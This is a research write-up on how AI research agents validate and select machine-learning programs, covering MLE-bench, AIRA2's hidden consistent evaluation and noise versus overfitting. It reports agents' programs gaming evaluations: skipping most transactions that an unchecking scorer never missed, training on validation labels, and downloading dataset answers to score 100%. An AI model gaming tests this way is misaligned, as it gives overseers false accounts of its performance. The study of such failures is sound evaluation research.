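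On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud computing sites, a method called EvoX ranked last by its average result over 40 runs but first by its best result. Its rival OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. On a geometry problem, EvoX overtook the method with the best average when ranked by best result. Because the averages cover all 40 runs, a single bad run doesn't explain these reversals. Some methods gain more than others from repeated attempts. A researcher who runs each method once can't see this, and luck also affects the comparison.

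The best programs from 40 runs form a new group of finalists, and the top scorer may just be lucky. On a task about scheduling database transactions, every evaluation used a new random workload, so Oved and colleagues scored each run's best program again to reduce the noise. One winner still scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It scheduled one of the 100 transactions in each workload and skipped the rest, and the scoring program didn't check for missing ones. This trick appeared in two of that method's 40 runs. Scoring those programs on more workloads would have confirmed their lead, because the trick works on every workload.

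## Why did a fixed, hidden split help AI research agents?

Resplitting helped random and Bayesian searches that used holdout, but searches in which language models write whole machine learning programs seem to benefit from a fixed split. When researchers at Meta gave such a search a single fixed validation set and hid its labels, the results improved greatly and kept improving for three days.

### A benchmark of past competitions

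Most of the evidence comes from MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can do machine learning engineering from start to finish, which uses 75 past Kaggle competitions (*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, 2026). The benchmark divides each competition's training data into a new training set and a hidden test set, and compares an agent's test score with the human leaderboard (Jin, Li and colleagues, *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026). A high enough place earns a bronze, silver or gold medal. In late 2024, the best system at the time won medals in 17% of the competitions, and by early 2026 the best one won medals in over 60%.

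According to *MLExpert* (2026), agents in MLE-bench improve their solutions by running code and checking it on validation data that they set aside themselves. Each candidate solution is therefore a complete program that prepares the data, trains a model, writes out predictions and usually estimates its own score.

### The loss from choosing on validation scores

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, compared several such searches on 22 of the competitions, giving each run 24 hours. They tested an evolutionary search, greedy searches, which always modify the best program so far, and a tree search, which sometimes goes back to programs it has tested less. All of them used the average score from five-fold cross-validation as fitness. But each program contained its own cross-validation code, and another language model read the score from the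 program's printed output, so two candidates might have used different folds or even different ways of scoring.

For AIDE, an earlier greedy agent, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

To find out how much this mismatch cost, Toledo and colleagues compared three settings:

1. Validation scores guide the search and pick the final program, as usual.
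2. Validation scores guide the search, but test scores pick the final program.
3. Test scores do both.

Picking the final program by test score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using test scores throughout raised it by 9.4 points for the tree search, 12.4 for the evolutionary search, and 15 to 16.6 for the two greedy searches. For the tree and evolutionary searches, the two changes helped about equally, so nearly all the loss in medal rate came from not choosing better programs that the searches had already found.

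The gain of 9 to 13 points is an upper limit on what better validation could recover, because a program chosen for its test score may have scored well by luck. In the Delft experiments, the advantage of choosing by test accuracy on CIFAR-10 disappeared on new images. Still, some of the gain looks recoverable. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result added about 10%, so a better program was often near the top of the ranking.

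### One split, drawn once and hidden

Toledo and colleagues called the mismatch systematic overfitting. Many of the same researchers later doubted this. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected that the agents' scores were simply unreliable, and built an evolutionary search in which the agents don't do the scoring.

In AIRA2, eight agents work at once. Whenever one finishes, the search picks one or two candidates from the population for that agent to improve or combine. The chance of picking the candidate ranked r out of N is proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. In a population of ten, the top candidate gets 45% of the picks and the runner-up 27%, so one falsely high score can redirect much of the search.

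The scoring procedure, called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works like this:

1. Before the search, the researchers randomly divide the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for selection. Every candidate in every run gets the same division.
2. The agents see only the training labels, and can run their own experiments on that data.
3. When an agent submits a program, a separate system runs it and scores its predictions on the validation set. The agent learns the score and nothing else.
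4. The search uses this score as the candidate's fitness.
5. At the end, the search returns the candidate that does best on the selection set, which has had no influence until then.
6. The researchers score that candidate on the test set, without retraining it on the other 20% of the data.

(The paper calls the second set the search set and the third the validation set.)

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. Their main measure is percentile rank, which is 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1) for an agent that would have placed R-th among N entries. For example, placing 250th out of 1,000 gives 75.1. The table compares the full system with one that lacks the protocol and one that keeps the protocol but has no evolution, so it makes every attempt from scratch.

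| Version | Rank at 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Any medal, 24 hours | Gold, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% | 32.2% |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% | 30.7% |
| With the protocol, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 45.9% | 23.5% |

Without the protocol, the rank stalled after the first day. The paper also calls this a decline, but the rank fell by only 0.5 points, far less than the standard error of about 4, and the share of runs with a medal rose slightly, to 47.5%.

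The protocol's gain is large whether taken from the paper's text (13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72) or from its table (15.0 and 19.7). The figures may differ because of uneven averaging. Thirty competitions with three runs each make 90 runs, but the medal rates without the protocol only fit a total of 101 (46.5% is 47 out of 101). Some competitions must then have had more runs than others, so averaging over runs would give a different result from averaging over competitions. Alternatively, the gains in the text may be for choosing the winner on the validation set, which would put the full system at 69.8 and 74.7, slightly below its results with the selection set.

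The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, when the search had tried few candidates, and it grew only to 19.7 points after 72 hours. If the gap came from overfitting that builds up as a search learns from its scores, it should have started small and grown.

The protocol also seems to have prevented bad failures more than it improved the best runs. At 24 hours it raised the share of runs with any medal by 11 points, but the share with gold by only 1.5. The standard errors also suggest this, since they imply a standard deviation of about 42 points without the protocol and 33 with it. The largest possible standard deviation for a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and averages 57 is just under 50, so many of the runs without the protocol must have finished near the top or bottom.

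### Was it noise or overfitting?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising the data. Their evidence is that test results kept improving under the protocol even when they chose the winner on the validation set, which the search had been optimising. Choosing on the unseen selection set instead made very little difference.

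The second reason is good evidence against adaptive overfitting. The validation and selection sets were the same size and were used to score the same candidates, but only the validation set had guided the search. If the search had overfit to the validation set, choosing by selection-set scores should have produced clearly better winners.

Neither reason rules out overfitting from selection, which results from noise and would affect both sets equally. Under the protocol, the chosen program still ranked about 4 points below the one with the best test score.

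Steady improvement on the test set is also weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because overfitting can slow progress without reversing it. In the experiments by Schröder and colleagues, Bayesian searches overfitted their validation sets but still found better candidates than random search did.

The search was also short, which left less opportunity to overfit. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, an agent with one processor can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. At that rate, eight processors would test 24 to 480 in three days, compared with 10,000 in a default run of TPOT. They add that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

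### What else changed along with the split

Turning the protocol off changed much more than whether the split was fixed. This table's last column describes the searches where Nagler and colleagues found that resplitting helped.

| | AIRA2 without the protocol | AIRA2 with the protocol | Resplit holdout (Nagler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divides the data? | each agent, in its own way | the researchers, once | the researchers, at random for each candidate |
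| Who computes the score? | the candidate's own code | a separate system | the same code for every candidate |
| Can whoever writes the candidate see the validation labels? | yes | no | no, the search sees only scores |
| What decides the winner? | self-reported scores | a selection set | validation scores |

With resplit holdout, the noise comes only from which examples land in which part, so it is equally likely to raise or lower any candidate's score. An agent that designs its own validation, however, can make errors that always raise its program's score.

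Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a scoring bug in an agent's program for a competition to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether they would call a tie. The program stored the right answers as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned a log loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on this score will permanently rank the program as the best. The program would score 0.0 on any split, new or fixed, as long as it scored itself, so only scoring its predictions outside the program catches the error.

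Data leaking between the training and validation sets is a less obvious problem. Suppose a medical dataset has several scans of each patient, and a program divides the scans at random. Some patients will then have scans in both sets, and the program's score will be too high on every random split. In an evolutionary search, the programs descended from this one will probably copy its validation code, so their scores will be inflated too.

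The protocol also hides the validation labels, which stops agents from training on them. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, agents told to raise their validation score by any means often trained on those labels. Hiding the labels works only if the agents can't find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks outside MLE-bench, and it beat the best published result on 11. They inspected the code and found that five of these successes relied on shortcuts. For a set of questions about financial reports, one program downloaded the dataset's original files, looked up the answers and scored 100%.

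The fixed split may still have helped by itself. Resplitting does badly when one good candidate competes with many slightly worse ones, and an agent search tries so few candidates that a big improvement may come from just one of them. We can't tell from the AIRA2 experiment how much of the gain came from keeping the split fixed.

### A hidden split without evolution

A later experiment comes closer to testing the hidden split alone. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, had agents based on the language model GLM 5.2 make independent attempts at 29 MLE-bench competitions. Each attempt could take up to six hours, with 12 hours in total per competition, and the attempt with the best validation score became the submission. They compared four ways of validating:

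| How the attempts were validated | Rank of the chosen attempt | Rank of the best attempt on the test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt designs its own validation | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| The same, with strict written rules | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| One fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| All attempts start from one simple solution and its visible split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

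The hidden split narrowed the gap by about a point but didn't improve the chosen attempt. It also lowered the rank of the best attempt, perhaps because the agents had less data to train on. Starting from a shared solution narrowed the gap most, but it lowered the best attempt by almost 5 points, probably because the attempts became too similar. The 95% confidence intervals for the chosen attempts extend two to four points either way, so none of the differences between them is clear.

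This is far from the 15 to 20 points in AIRA2. One explanation is that evolution makes a program with a false score the parent of many others, which can't happen when attempts are independent. Toledo and colleagues' result counts against this, since their evolutionary search lost almost nothing by following validation scores until the final choice. But they ran a single processor for one day, which left little time for false scores to accumulate. The agents in the later study may also have made fewer scoring errors, because they could run and check their code before submitting it.

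Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the gap depends mainly on whether the scores are comparable. In their 24-hour tests, the gap was 6.8 points for independent attempts, each of which validated in its own way, but only 1.9 points for an agent that worked in one unbroken session and reused its validation code. They note that, if the hypothesis is right, the gap should be wider when validation methods vary more across attempts, but they did not test this.

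### When the fixed set is too small

Consistent scoring isn't enough if there is too little data. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. Every candidate answered the same 30 questions three times, giving 90 answers per candidate. The questions came from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. They then tested the winner on the 2025 competition.

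Gideoni and colleagues compared two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a random search that asked a language model for 50 scaffolds and kept the best. They also tested a hand-designed majority-vote scaffold, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points from validation to test for all three searches, but by only about 5 for the majority vote. The 2025 test questions were probably harder, which would explain about 5 points of each drop. When the researchers ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, accuracy was lower than the searches had reported.

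Luck can account for most of the extra drop. By their estimate, each question needs more than 60 answers to reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy to 0.5 points, so with three answers per question the standard deviation is at least 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest score would be about 5 points above their true accuracy, which is close to the difference between the searches and the majority vote.

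The questions never changed in this experiment, so the luck came from the language model's varying answers. Running every scaffold on every question 60 times would cost more than 20 times as much, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, in which every scaffold takes a small test and only the promising ones take a larger one. To choose among those, they estimate the probability of dominance, the chance that a single run of one scaffold beats a single run of each of the others. With this method, the random search found a scaffold that did much better on the 2025 questions, but it only tied with the ten-answer majority vote, which it had a 49.5% chance of beating in a single run.

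The study also included ten MLE-bench competitions. In one of its simple methods, a language model writes programs in batches. Before each new batch, the model sees a few randomly chosen programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Validation scores are used only to choose the final program. This method matched or beat AIDE, which always works on its top-scoring program, in six of the ten competitions. Ten competitions are too few to rank the two methods, but AIDE's self-reported scores evidently didn't help it much in deciding what to improve. In AIRA2, where the scores came from outside the agent, evolution beat independent attempts by 7.8 points after 24 hours and 10.8 after 72.

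### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what helped AIRA2, one could run the same search in five versions, each differing from the one before in a single respect:

| Version | Who chooses the split? | Who scores? | Validation labels | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent | the agent | visible | varies with the program |
| 2 | the agent | a separate system | visible | varies with the program |
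| 3 | the researchers | a separate system | visible | fixed |
| 4 | the researchers | a separate system | hidden | fixed |
| 5 | the researchers | a separate system | hidden | new for each candidate |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 would measure the harm from scoring errors like the false log loss of 0.0. Comparing versions 2 and 3 would measure the harm from leaks and from scores that are not comparable, and comparing versions 3 and 4 would measure the value of hiding the labels. Comparing versions 4 and 5 would test resplitting directly, a test that is missing so far.

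Version 5 needn't require extra training. The researchers could hide 20% of the data and score each candidate on a random half of it, while version 4 always used the same half. The agents would have the same training data in both versions. Every version would also need a selection set, so the researchers could choose the winner with and without it and see whether the search had adapted to its validation data.

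Three runs per competition would not be enough. AIRA2's standard errors were about 4 points, which would hide a 5-point difference between two versions unless researchers compared the versions competition by competition and ran each one more often. Researchers should also include some small datasets on which a model trains in seconds, so that a search could try thousands of candidates and adaptive overfitting would have a real chance to appear.
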